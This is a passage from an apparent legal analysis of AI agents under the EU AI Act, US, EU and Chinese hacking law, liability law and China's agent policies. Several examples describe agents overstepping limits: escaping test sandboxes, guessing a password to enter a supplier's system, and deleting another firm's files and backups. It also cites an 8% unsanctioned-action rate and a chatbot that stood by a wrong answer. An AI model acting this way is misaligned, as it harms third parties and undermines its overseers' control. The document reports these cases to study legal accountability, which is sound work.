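The Act is a clear case of layering. It takes its assessments and market surveillance from product safety law and leaves that law and the GDPR in force. The chapter on general-purpose models is a layer within the Act, and the Omnibus added another with the ninth ban. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, but this is not drift because it openly revised the text.

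The high-risk rules have not started to apply, so they can't have lost their effect yet and are only a candidate for drift. Suppose that in 2028 employers begin to replace dedicated recruitment software, which the rules cover, with office agents whose providers have carefully excluded recruitment from the stated purpose. The same text would then protect fewer job applicants. Providers must register most high-risk systems in an EU database, so researchers could compare the registered recruitment systems with the tools employers use.

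The Act is better protected against drift than the American minimum wage was. The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it without new legislation. It can also adjust the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It may need to, because more models will cross the threshold as budgets grow, while better training methods let capable models stay below it. The Commission cannot on its own change the Act's central idea that a system's provider decides what the system is for.

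If that idea fails, it will be difficult to call the result deliberate. Legislators reopened the Act in 2026, when companies were already using agents widely, but the Commission's summary of the changes includes no rule on agents. They missed an opportunity, but that isn't evidence that anyone rejected a realistic proposal in order to keep agents out of the Act.

By contrast, the Commission thinks a test can fall within the Act if the model escapes. If the Court of Justice accepts this, that would be conversion, because the Court would have turned rules about supplying a product into rules about containing one.

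## Computer intrusion law when an agent goes where it should not

Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in China, the EU and the US, whether or not the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The offence generally requires entering a system without permission and on purpose. AI agents complicate both requirements, because an agent may enter a shop's website with its user's permission but against the shop's wishes, or enter a system that nobody had in mind when they set it to work.

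### The offences

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) dates from 1986. Its broadest provision makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Since Congress widened it in 1996, it has covered practically any computer connected to the internet. Victims can also sue if losses reach $5,000 within a year, and companies often sue each other under the Act.

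The CFAA does not define "without authorization", so the courts have had to interpret it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to search a licence-plate database, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) places the ruling in a line of cases that confine the Act to actual intrusion.

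The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentional access "without right", at least when the intruder gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Separate offences cover intentional interference with systems and data. These are minimum rules, so national laws can be stricter. Under the directive's preamble, breaking a website's terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability, nor should access by someone who did not know it was unauthorised.

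Article 285 of China's Criminal Law originally covered only intrusions into systems used for state affairs, national defence and advanced science. In 2009 the legislature added an offence of breaking into other systems to take data or control them, if the circumstances are serious. A 2011 judicial interpretation set a fairly low threshold for this, at 20 controlled computers or a loss of 10,000 yuan (about US$1,500). Article 286 punishes people who disrupt a system or delete its data with serious consequences, even if they did not break in.

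### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on agents concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, and its optional agent, the Assistant. If a user asks for toilet paper, the Assistant can find some on Amazon and buy it through the user's account. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short piece of text called the user-agent string. Comet sent Google Chrome's, so Amazon could not tell the Assistant from a human customer.

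HaystackID, an electronic evidence company, gives the timeline. Amazon says it approached Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025, and on 31 October it sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop. Perplexity responded with a blog post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation". Amazon sued on 4 November under the CFAA and California's equivalent law, saying it was protecting customers' accounts. Yona notes in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* that Perplexity suggested Amazon was more worried about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements.

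On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues, barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordering the company to destroy the data they had collected. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Facebook users had given Power, a rival service, access to their accounts, but Facebook then told Power to stay out. The court held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook. On that reasoning, an Amazon customer's permission is not enough for an agent that Amazon has banned. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

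On 4 August a unanimous three-judge panel vacated it. The panel held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers, because the user had accessed them. Some coverage reduced the ruling to the opinion's statement that an agent is a tool and not a person, but that statement was a step towards this narrower holding.

The panel first looked at the path the data took. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), only the browser on the user's own computer communicated with Amazon. The Assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions but never contacted Amazon directly. The panel then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to gain access. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, so it does not cover the Assistant itself.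 The panel decided that the user had gained access with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to access by Perplexity.

Because the CFAA is also a criminal law, the panel resolved any ambiguity against liability. It worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) adds that the panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and thought an injunction would limit consumers' choice.

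The panel's treatment of the California law is less convincing. That law also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed, and Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant its next instructions, which looks much like causing access. The panel replied that the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that the California law is broader.

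The panel did not reach the question of authorisation, including whether a user's permission is enough without the platform's, so *Power Ventures* still stands. It limited the ruling to the record before it, left open whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest bid, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the August ruling stayed in place. The lawsuit continues before Chesney.

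The result may therefore depend on where an agent runs. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, uses its own virtual computer. If such an agent connects to a shop from its provider's servers, a court could decide that the provider is accessing the shop's site and needs the shop's permission as well as the user's. Two agents could then make the same purchase for the same customer, but only the provider whose agent connects from its own servers would risk breaking a federal hacking law.

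Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that courts should ask whether the agent was acting for the user. If it was, courts would presume that the provider had the user's right of access. The presumption would end if the provider used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product. This test is better than one based on where a server is located, at least for agents that stay within accounts their users are allowed to open.

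### Whose intent counts

Nobody in the Amazon case disputed that customers wanted to enter the shop. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, says this made hard questions about an AI's "intent" irrelevant. Those questions matter more when an agent goes somewhere its user did not choose.

Suppose a buyer asks an agent to find a supplier's latest price list. The agent comes across the login page of the supplier's internal system, guesses a weak password and downloads the list. The buyer never thought about the internal system, the company that sold the agent offered it for ordinary research, and nobody at the company that built the model has heard of the supplier.

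| | US: CFAA | EU: 2013 directive | China: Articles 285 and 286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state required | Intent to access without authorisation | Intent, as national law defines it | Intent, including knowingly allowing a harmful result |
| Careless entry | No offence | States need not make it an offence | No offence |
| When a company is liable | An employee commits the offence at work, at least partly for the company's benefit | A senior person commits it for the company's benefit, or poor supervision lets someone under its authority do so | The company commits it; responsible staff are punished too |

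Under the CFAA, probably nobody in this example has committed a crime. The agent is not a person, and neither the buyer nor the vendor meant to enter a private system. The buyer meant to get a price list, and the vendor meant its agent to use websites in general. The Senate committee that worked on the 1986 Act wanted to punish intentional intrusions, not mistaken, inadvertent or careless ones. Wu's test does not help here, because the agent was acting for the buyer, who had no right of access to pass on. If the buyer read the agent's log and told it to go back next month, the second entry would be intentional.

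A developer cannot escape liability just because software picked the target. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. He had not meant to do any damage and had not picked the machines one by one. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law at the time required him to intend only the access, not the damage. But Morris wanted his program to get into other people's computers, whereas those running the 2026 security tests meant to attack a network they thought was theirs. The testers were more like a security consultant who mistypes an address and attacks the wrong company.

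Commentators mostly expect no charges over those tests, partly because no human decided to break in (Techdirt, *Ninth Circuit*, 2026). At the end of July the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) found no cases on criminal liability for autonomous hacking by agents. In June 2026 the president ordered the Justice Department to prioritise bad actors who use agents for harmful purposes (Baker McKenzie, *Legal Accountability for AI Agents*, 2026), but such people already have the required intent.

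The CFAA punishes a person who recklessly damages a computer only if that person intentionally entered it without authorisation. A company that recklessly releases an agent has not made such an entry. The Act also expressly rules out lawsuits under it for negligently designed software.

The harder case is a developer with good figures on its agent's behaviour. If the agent breaks into a system in 8% of runs, roughly the rate of unsanctioned action in the UK institute's test, a break-in on any one run is unlikely, but the chance of at least one in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. Courts sometimes treat a practically certain result as an intended one. They are much more reluctant when the certainty is only statistical, because the same reasoning would mean that a carmaker intends the deaths it knows some of its cars will cause. A prosecutor would have a better case if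 the developer knew that a particular test setup was connected to the internet and ran it anyway.

Charging a company rather than an individual doesn't help the prosecutor much. One engineer may know that a network is online while another knows that the model ignores warnings. Some US courts have combined what different employees knew to establish what their company knew, but they have been wary of attributing to the company an intention that no single employee had. A company that deliberately avoids checking its network is in a weaker position, because the law often treats wilful blindness as knowledge.

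Developers may be more exposed in parts of Europe and in China. The EU directive leaves the meaning of intent to national law, and in Germany it generally includes conditional intent, where someone sees a result as a real possibility and accepts it. Under Chinese law, a person also acts intentionally if they know that an act will cause harm and allow it to happen. A developer that had seen the 8% figure and released the agent without new safeguards would be at greater legal risk under these standards than under the CFAA. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer accepted the risk, and a developer that honestly believed its safeguards would work could argue that it did not.

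The EU's rule on corporate liability covers a company whose poor supervision lets a person under its authority commit an offence. An agent is not a person, so the rule may not cover a company that fails to supervise an agent, even though it would cover the same failure with an employee.

An agent can do damage without breaking in. The agent that deleted the packaging line's software had permission to be on the server. The CFAA punishes damage by someone with authorised access only if the damage was intentional, and Article 286 of China's Criminal Law also requires intent. Damage done while clearing space on a server would normally meet neither standard.

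Much of the evidence about intent will consist of prompts and logs. HaystackID notes that these may be split between the user's device and the provider's servers, and that a user's duty to preserve evidence does not stop the provider from deleting the records it holds.

### A hacking law for commercial disputes

Congress's 1986 ban on access without authorisation was aimed at people who broke into computers. Amazon used it to control which software its customers could shop with. This is an attempt at conversion, because the purpose is new but the wording of the ban has changed little. Congress made this use possible by adding the right to sue in 1994 and widening the Act's scope in 1996, both cases of layering. The March injunction went further by applying *Power Ventures* to an agent.

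The August ruling reversed part of this conversion, but the CFAA still affects the terms on which agents use websites, because companies now have a reason to design around it. Wilson Sonsini advises operators of agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. Avoiding these connections has little to do with website security, because an agent on a customer's laptop can do just as much in the customer's account as one on a remote server.

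Critics say that this use of the Act favours large companies. The EFF argues that large companies use it to bully upstarts, and even a developer who wins has to pay for the defence. Wu notes that Amazon has its own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", which makes purchases on other retailers' sites. If any website could ban an agent and federal law enforced the ban, established companies could strike deals with one another while small developers waited for permission. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, also considers the decision a win for independent journalism and research into platforms.

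Website owners have a legitimate interest in keeping some software out. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, says Amazon made its wishes very clear and asks why the law shouldn't support them. He also expects website owners to claim more control than they need. Amazon can also enforce its wishes in other ways, such as by blocking software or closing the accounts of customers who break its terms. Wu found no sign in the record that Amazon had closed any accounts over the Assistant, presumably because those customers were spending money.

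The intent requirement also makes the Act easier to use against a competitor than after an accident. A competitor sells a product with a known purpose, and a single letter can show that it knew it was unwelcome. If it carries on, its intent is hard to deny, although since August a plaintiff must also show that the competitor itself gained access. In the price-list example, the supplier can send a letter only after the break-in. An employee who guessed the password to get the list would probably have committed a crime, but when an agent does so unprompted, there may be no offender. The Act has begun to drift in this respect, because it protects the supplier less than it did when only people could guess passwords.

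## Liability for harm an agent causes

Even if nobody committed a crime when the agent guessed the supplier's password, the supplier could still sue for damages. A civil claim needs only a harm and somebody the law holds responsible for it. The claimant doesn't have to show that the agent processed personal data, published anything or had a high-risk purpose, or that anyone intended the harm. Liability law therefore applies more broadly than the other older laws, which makes it the best evidence that old law is enough for AI agents.

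Most claims between strangers depend on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. What counts as reasonable depends on the risks people know about, so the standard can rise without anyone rewriting the law. Courts applied it to railways and cars, and they now apply it to software. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram (Zhao, *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*). In the summer of 2026, AI companies published examples of agents with broad permissions acting recklessly, so few companies can still claim to be surprised when an agent does this. Hong Wu argues in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* that fault should remain the general rule for AI. In Wu's view, the label "high-risk" does not by itself justify liability without fault, and a fault rule lets courts weigh what each party did.

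### Agency and contract

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American case law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not an agent.

An employer is liable when an employee carelessly harms someone at work, even if the employer chose and supervised that employee well. But a program owes nobody a duty of care, so it can't be negligent, and a claimant normally has to show that the person using it was negligent. The company behind the software can still be a legal agent. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software.

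Contract rules are simpler. Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed the agents' actions. The shop that sold the €2,400 laptop would have little trouble enforcing the sale in the United States. The act also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a company's automated system, such as typing the wrong quantity, but this protection doesn't cover mistakes made by a shopper's own agent.

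China's E-Commerce Law likewise binds parties who use automated systems to make contracts, but a Hangzhou court has set a limit. According to 浙江法治报 (2026), a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus inaccurately. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan (about US$15,000) if it was wrong. It admitted the mistake after Liang showed it the university's admissions information, and Liang sued the company for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI system cannot make a legal declaration of intent, that the promise was not the company's either, and that the company owed Liang nothing.

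The result is sensible, since nobody had set up the chatbot to offer compensation. It is less clear how a court would rule if a customer service agent with authority to grant refunds granted one that was too large. The company would find it harder to disown that refund, because it had chosen to let software make that kind of promise.

### Negligence and California's AB 316

An American claimant who has no contract with the defendant will usually rely on negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, causing a loss the law compensates. American product liability law is less demanding in some cases, but courts disagree about whether software is a product.

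California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Without this rule, a company could have tried to argue that its agent's decision was an independent event that broke the causal chain between the company's conduct and the loss.

AB 316 doesn't itself make anyone liable. The claimant must still prove every element of negligence, and the defendant may still offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. For emergent behaviour, those two arguments rely on much the same facts, so AB 316 may change how lawyers phrase the defence more than how often it succeeds. Its main benefit is that a company has to explain what it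 did to prevent the harm instead of only blaming the software.

### The EU's liability rules

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date.

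The directive covers software, including cloud software, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Nannini and colleagues list the directive among the laws that providers of agents face. An agent's vendor would count as its manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying model could be liable as the maker of a defective component. When judging safety, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release, so a vendor can't rely only on how the agent behaved when it was sold.

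Claimants also get help with proof. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

But the directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. It fits cases such as an insulin agent giving the wrong dose or a home assistant deleting family photographs. Businesses, which account for much of the use of agents, have to rely on their own country's ordinary negligence law.

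The European Commission had planned to help with those claims too. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

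### China's Civil Code and the court's opinion

China's Civil Code makes people liable for harm they cause through fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Before autumn 2026, it was often unclear how this applied to AI. Ding (2025), in *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*, wrote that victims of crashes involving automated cars did not know whom to sue or on what basis. However, a Guangzhou court had already held an AI provider liable over generated content for failing to take reasonable care.

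On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published a 24-article opinion on AI disputes, a policy document that guides lower courts. Zhao explains that such opinions create no new law but carry a good deal of practical authority.

According to the law professor Sun Haoliang (2026) in *规则转译*, the opinion places AI in physical form, such as self-driving cars, under product liability, and generative AI, in principle, under fault liability. Article 3 of the opinion sets a more general rule, which applies fault liability wherever no statute expressly imposes liability without fault or presumes fault. Product liability is one of the exceptions, because the Civil Code makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. Robots and vehicles therefore face a stricter standard, but it comes from existing legislation and not from a special rule for robots.

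To decide whether someone was at fault, courts must consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what precautions its developer and provider took and could have taken, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm. According to Sun, medical or financial uses raise the provider's duty of care but do not change the basis of liability.

Sun justifies fault-based liability for generative AI by arguing that it mainly outputs information and doesn't directly injure anyone. This reasoning fits agents badly. An agent that deletes a company's files has no physical form, but it has done more than output information. The reasoning fits even less well when an agent steers a warehouse robot, and the robot's maker and the agent's vendor might then face different rules for the same accident. In *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms*, Li (2026) reported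 that a judicial official in Hangzhou outlined "layered liability" for AI robots in June.

For generative AI, the opinion adapts the Civil Code's notice rule, under which a platform must act once someone tells it about unlawful material. A provider whose chatbot defames somebody is liable if it fails to stop the defamation promptly after a notice. A court official quoted in *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) reasoned that providers can't foresee every input or check every output. Even without a notice, however, judges could hold a provider liable for ignoring obvious infringement, according to members of the court's adjudication committee cited in *技术不是“免责牌”* (People's Court Daily, 2026).

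The notice rule works for a false claim that a chatbot may repeat, but it doesn't help with a payment or a deletion, which is complete before anyone can complain. In any case, the rule concerns rights such as reputation and privacy.

Fang Jianzhong (2026) writes in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* that the standard for finding fault and the limits of the exemptions for open and closed models remain hard to apply. The open-source exemption is in the opinion's part on intellectual property. It says courts may find developers not liable if they share code modules free of charge and publicly explain the modules' functions and safety risks. If courts extended this exemption to other harms, someone harmed by an agent built on an open model would have one fewer defendant to sue.

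### A loss of $200,000

Suppose the packaging firm shares a server with a bakery in the same building, and the two have no contract. The firm asks its agent to free up space, and the agent deletes the bakery's ordering system. Rebuilding the system costs $20,000, and the bakery loses $180,000 in profit on orders it can't fill.

All three companies deny fault. The model's developer has never heard of the bakery. The vendor that built the agent points out that the firm chose which folders the agent could reach. The firm asked only for more space and relied on a professional product.

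The bakery's best claim is against the firm, which gave software the power to delete other people's files and kept no backup. A judge can see that this was careless without understanding the language model. The vendor may also be liable if its agent could delete files permanently without asking. A claim against the developer is weaker, unless its tests had shown such deletions and it had not warned the vendor.

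Assume that a court finds the firm and the vendor equally at fault and clears the developer, and that the vendor is insolvent.

| | California | EU: directive | EU: German law | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Negligence | Defective product | Fault | Fault |
| Main obstacle | Is lost data damage to property? | The claimant is a business | Did the bakery have a protected right in the data? | Will the court compensate lost profit? |
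| Owed by the firm if the claim succeeds | $200,000 | – | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Bakery recovers | $200,000 or nothing | Nothing | $200,000 or nothing | $100,000 or less |

In California the whole sum may depend on whether deleting data counts as damaging property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that businesses near a gas leak could not recover purely financial losses in negligence, because the leak had not damaged their property. Lost profit is easier to claim when it follows from property damage, but American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance cases, about whether lost data counts. If the court treats the deletion as property damage, the bakery can collect the full amount from either defendant, because California makes each liable for all of the economic loss. If the jury finds the bakery 25% at fault for keeping no backup of its own, it gets $150,000.

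German courts have treated deleted data as damage to the disk that held it, which helps the server's owner more than a bakery whose loss is purely financial. France has no general bar on recovering such losses, so the bakery would probably do better there than in Germany.

In China, Article 1172 of the Civil Code makes each wrongdoer pay its own share when separate acts cause the same harm, or an equal share if the shares can't be determined. The court's opinion relies on this article for crashes caused partly by a driver's mistake and partly by a defect in the car, according to Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026). Under this rule, the firm doesn't pay for the vendor's mistakes, but the bakery loses $100,000 when the vendor goes bankrupt.

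The firm would then want its money back from the vendor, but vendors often cap their liability by contract. If the cap is a year's fees of $12,000, a firm that has paid out $200,000 can recover at most $12,000.

### When nobody was careless

In this example somebody made an ordinary mistake. Suppose instead that the firm had limited the agent to one folder and kept backups on another machine. The agent gets out through a vulnerability nobody knew about, as OpenAI's models did in July, and deletes the bakery's system along with the backups. The firm and the vendor had taken every precaution an expert would have recommended, and nothing in the developer's tests suggested the model could do this. The bakery would probably recover nothing under a fault rule in any of the three systems.

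Foreseeability is the obvious difficulty. Since only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, the next company whose agent escapes the same way will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but the first victim still goes uncompensated. Reed and colleagues cite research arguing that responsibility makes sense only if one party has both the knowledge and the control, whereas in an agent supply chain commercial secrecy often keeps knowledge of a risk from the company that could act on it. Some risks also come from how several companies' components interact, and in those cases nobody had the knowledge to share.

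Under a rule based on defects, liability would not depend on whether anyone was careless, so the limits on the EU directive matter a great deal. The directive itself excludes liability when the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If an agent stays under the manufacturer's control after the sale, for instance through the cloud, knowledge gained during that period also counts, so the vendor has to keep up with new research. China's Product Quality Law has a similar exception, but only the knowledge available when the product entered circulation counts.

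Hong Wu objects that liability without fault would discourage useful products by making every developer pay for every loss, and Zhao reports that the Chinese court chose a fault rule partly for that reason. But if a company sells agents at a profit and nobody can identify a fault, that rule leaves the bakery with the loss, although it neither chose the agent nor gains from it. This is a good reason for strict liability towards strangers, at least for agents that can change or delete things outside their user's own systems. It is a weaker reason for strict liability towards customers, who can bargain or choose another product.

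Even if somebody was careless, the bakery must also prove causation, meaning that a particular failing led the agent to delete the files. This is hard because the agent might behave differently on a second run and, as Reed and colleagues point out, a model's account of its own reasoning may not be true. The relevant logs also belong to the defendants. The Chinese opinion would help here, because it lets a court accept one party's account of what evidence would show if the other party withholds that evidence without good reason. The Beijing News commentary on the opinion calls this unequal access to evidence the biggest problem in AI disputes. American claimants can demand documents before trial, though a small business may not be able to afford experts to interpret them. The withdrawn EU directive would have been most useful here, because it covered claims by businesses as well as consumers.

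Even a claimant who wins can collect only what the defendant can pay. The companies that turn models into agents are often small, while the developers with the most money are the furthest removed from the harm. Insurance could cover the shortfall, but insurers set prices using records of past losses, and few exist yet for agents. Ding noted in December 2025 that Chinese motor insurers still priced their policies on human fault and that cover for system failures was not compulsory.

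Some losses are too small for individual customers to sue over. If an AI travel agent adds $8 to each of 25,000 bookings through an unplanned tendency to choose more expensive options, the total is $200,000, but few customers will notice. US law allows class actions in such cases, but many companies' terms force customers into individual arbitration. The EU lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers, and in China consumer associations and prosecutors can bring cases in the public interest. All of these actions depend on somebody first noticing the pattern, which is harder if the agent gives each customer a plausible reason for its choice.

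### New rules, and a quiet loss of protection

The EU directive is an example of displacement, though a slow one, because the 1985 directive it replaces will continue to cover products already on the market. California's AB 316 is an example of layering, because the state added it to a civil code whose general duty of care dates from 1872. Using negligence law against a careless user of an agent is an ordinary application of existing law.

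Sun calls the Chinese opinion a "translation" of old rules to a new setting. Most of it is ordinary application too, since fault was already the default. The notice rule is closer to conversion. Legislators wrote it for material that users upload and platforms store, and the court now applies it to text that a model generates. The provider has no web link to remove, so a valid notice no longer needs to include one, and the remedy is to stop the model generating the material. The conversion is fairly mild because the aim is still to make intermediaries act once they know about the material.

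The rule on employers' liability is the most likely to drift. If a careless clerk had deleted the bakery's files, the clerk's employer would have been liable in the United States, France or China even if it was not at fault. German law presumes that the employer was at fault but lets it prove otherwise. When an agent does the clerk's job, the bakery has to prove that the firm itself was careless. People outside the firm therefore lose protection as software takes over the work, even though the text of the law hasn't changed. AB 316 doesn't restore that protection, because it removes a defence without making the firm liable for the agent as it would be for a clerk.

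How much this matters depends on how often agents cause harm that no careful person could have prevented, and there are no good figures on that. There is some sign that the EU has knowingly left the difficulty of proof in place, since the Commission had a realistic proposal for easing it and abandoned it.

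## Rules added for agents and frontier models in China and the United States

Liability law mostly applies after damage has occurred. In 2025 and 2026, China and two US states added rules that are meant to work earlier and that deal directly with agents or with frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The Chinese additions mainly concern what an agent may decide for its user, while the American ones require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Several of the additions are policy papers or voluntary standards, which are not legally binding.

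### China's Implementation Opinions on agents

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. The Opinions define an agent as a system that perceives, decides and acts autonomously. This definition covers office software, and later points extend it to robots that clean hotels or work at disaster sites. Much of the document promotes agents. According to the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the document carries out the State Council's "AI+" policy, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027.

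The Opinions sort decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make once the user has authorised them, and those the agent may make on its own. Users keep the right to know what the agent does by itself and the final say over it. The agent must stay within the user's authorisation.

The Opinions give no examples and do not assign the sorting to anyone. Geopolitechs mentions ordering goods, deleting files, emailing customers and approving loans as actions that someone will have to sort. A vendor of shopping agents might let its agent compare laptops freely, require authorisation for payments up to €800, and leave larger payments to the user. With those settings, the agent could not have bought the €2,400 laptop.

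Acts that nobody anticipated are harder to classify. An agent might open an account with a new supplier because the task seems to need one, and the vendor may not have classified that act. The rule against exceeding authorisation suggests that the agent should ask for permission. A vendor could build it that way, but the agent would interrupt users often. If the vendor lists only what is forbidden, the agent is allowed to do anything its designers didn't anticipate.

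Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that a series of permitted acts can add up to something the user never approved. For example, an agent may have permission to read a customer list and to send email, but not to email the list to a competitor.

The user's final say also has limits, because it can reverse a refundable booking but not a deletion without a backup. It protects only the user. If a firm authorises its agent to clear a shared server, the three classes don't protect a bakery whose files are on it.

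The CAC and the sector's own regulator are to decide which uses to allow in "sensitive sectors and key industries", and to apply filing, testing and product recalls there. The Opinions do not list these sectors, but they support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which is probably a fair guide to what is covered. Entertainment and everyday office work are regulated more lightly, through self-assessment, reporting, platforms' own rules and industry self-regulation. An office agent that can delete a company's files would therefore normally fall under the lighter rules.

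The Opinions do not bind companies directly. They contain no penalties and no effective date, and their preamble cites the "AI+" policy, not a statute, as their basis. Filing, testing and recall are to happen "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so a regulator needs legal authority from another source to recall an agent. The Opinions also call for faster research into regulations on agents, which suggests that they are not meant to be those regulations themselves.

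Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls them a policy document and finds that China has no dedicated rules for agents yet. *China AI Policy*, zh-ai-community's index of official documents up to 23 October 2026, lists no later binding measure on agents, but the index is incomplete.

Commentators who call the Opinions enforceable from 15 July 2026 have probably confused them with the humanlike-interaction measures, which took effect that day. The mistake is understandable, since Sarah Zhao's *China's new AI rules* groups the Opinions with the rules on companions and ethics as developments of July 2026. Headlines such as China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) may have added to the confusion, because the "agents" that the two apps withdrew were mostly chatbot personas.

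The Opinions still have some influence. They commit three powerful agencies to a programme and encourage industry associations to write their own rules. Associations and companies issued three pacts on agents within six months. A Chinese vendor therefore has good reason to design its agent around the three classes, but a user cannot sue the vendor simply for ignoring them.

### Law, standard or pledge

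Most of the other Chinese measures are also weaker than they sound. TC260, in the table, is the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards.

| Measure | Kind | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (in force 1 January 2026) | Law | The state, in general terms |
| Ethics-review measures (spring 2026) | Law | Universities, research institutes and companies that develop AI |
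| TC260's report on agent safety (spring 2026) | Study proposing standards | Nobody |
| Implementation Opinions (May 2026) | Policy | Government agencies |
| Agent interconnection documents (June 2026) | Voluntary standard | Nobody, unless a contract or a later rule adopts them |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance from a standards body | Nobody |
| Industry pacts (July, August and November 2026) | Pledge | Signatories, by their own promise |

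Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law is the only one of these rules that the national legislature passed. It commits the state to supporting AI research and to strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Kurtz and Krawiecka say the amendment introduces dedicated AI compliance provisions, but Article 20 sets no specific requirements for companies. AI Safety in China calls the change a policy signal that creates no new obligations for developers.

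Article 20 may matter more later, because it gives future AI rules a basis in statute. The same amendment raised the fines for breaking general network security duties to as much as 10 million yuan (about US$1.5 million) in the worst cases. Those duties apply whether or not a security weakness came from an agent.

The ethics-review measures, issued by the industry ministry and nine other bodies, have more immediate effect. They require organisations that develop AI to set up a committee to review projects before they go ahead. A draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but AI Safety in China notes that the final version dropped this condition. Outside experts must also review some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. An agent that adjusts patients' medication would probably need this outside review,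 but one that tidies a company's server probably would not.

An ethics committee can ask whether developers can control and stop their system, but it can't know what the system will do two years later with a particular customer's passwords. The measures also concern research and development, so a firm that only buys an agent doesn't seem to need a review.

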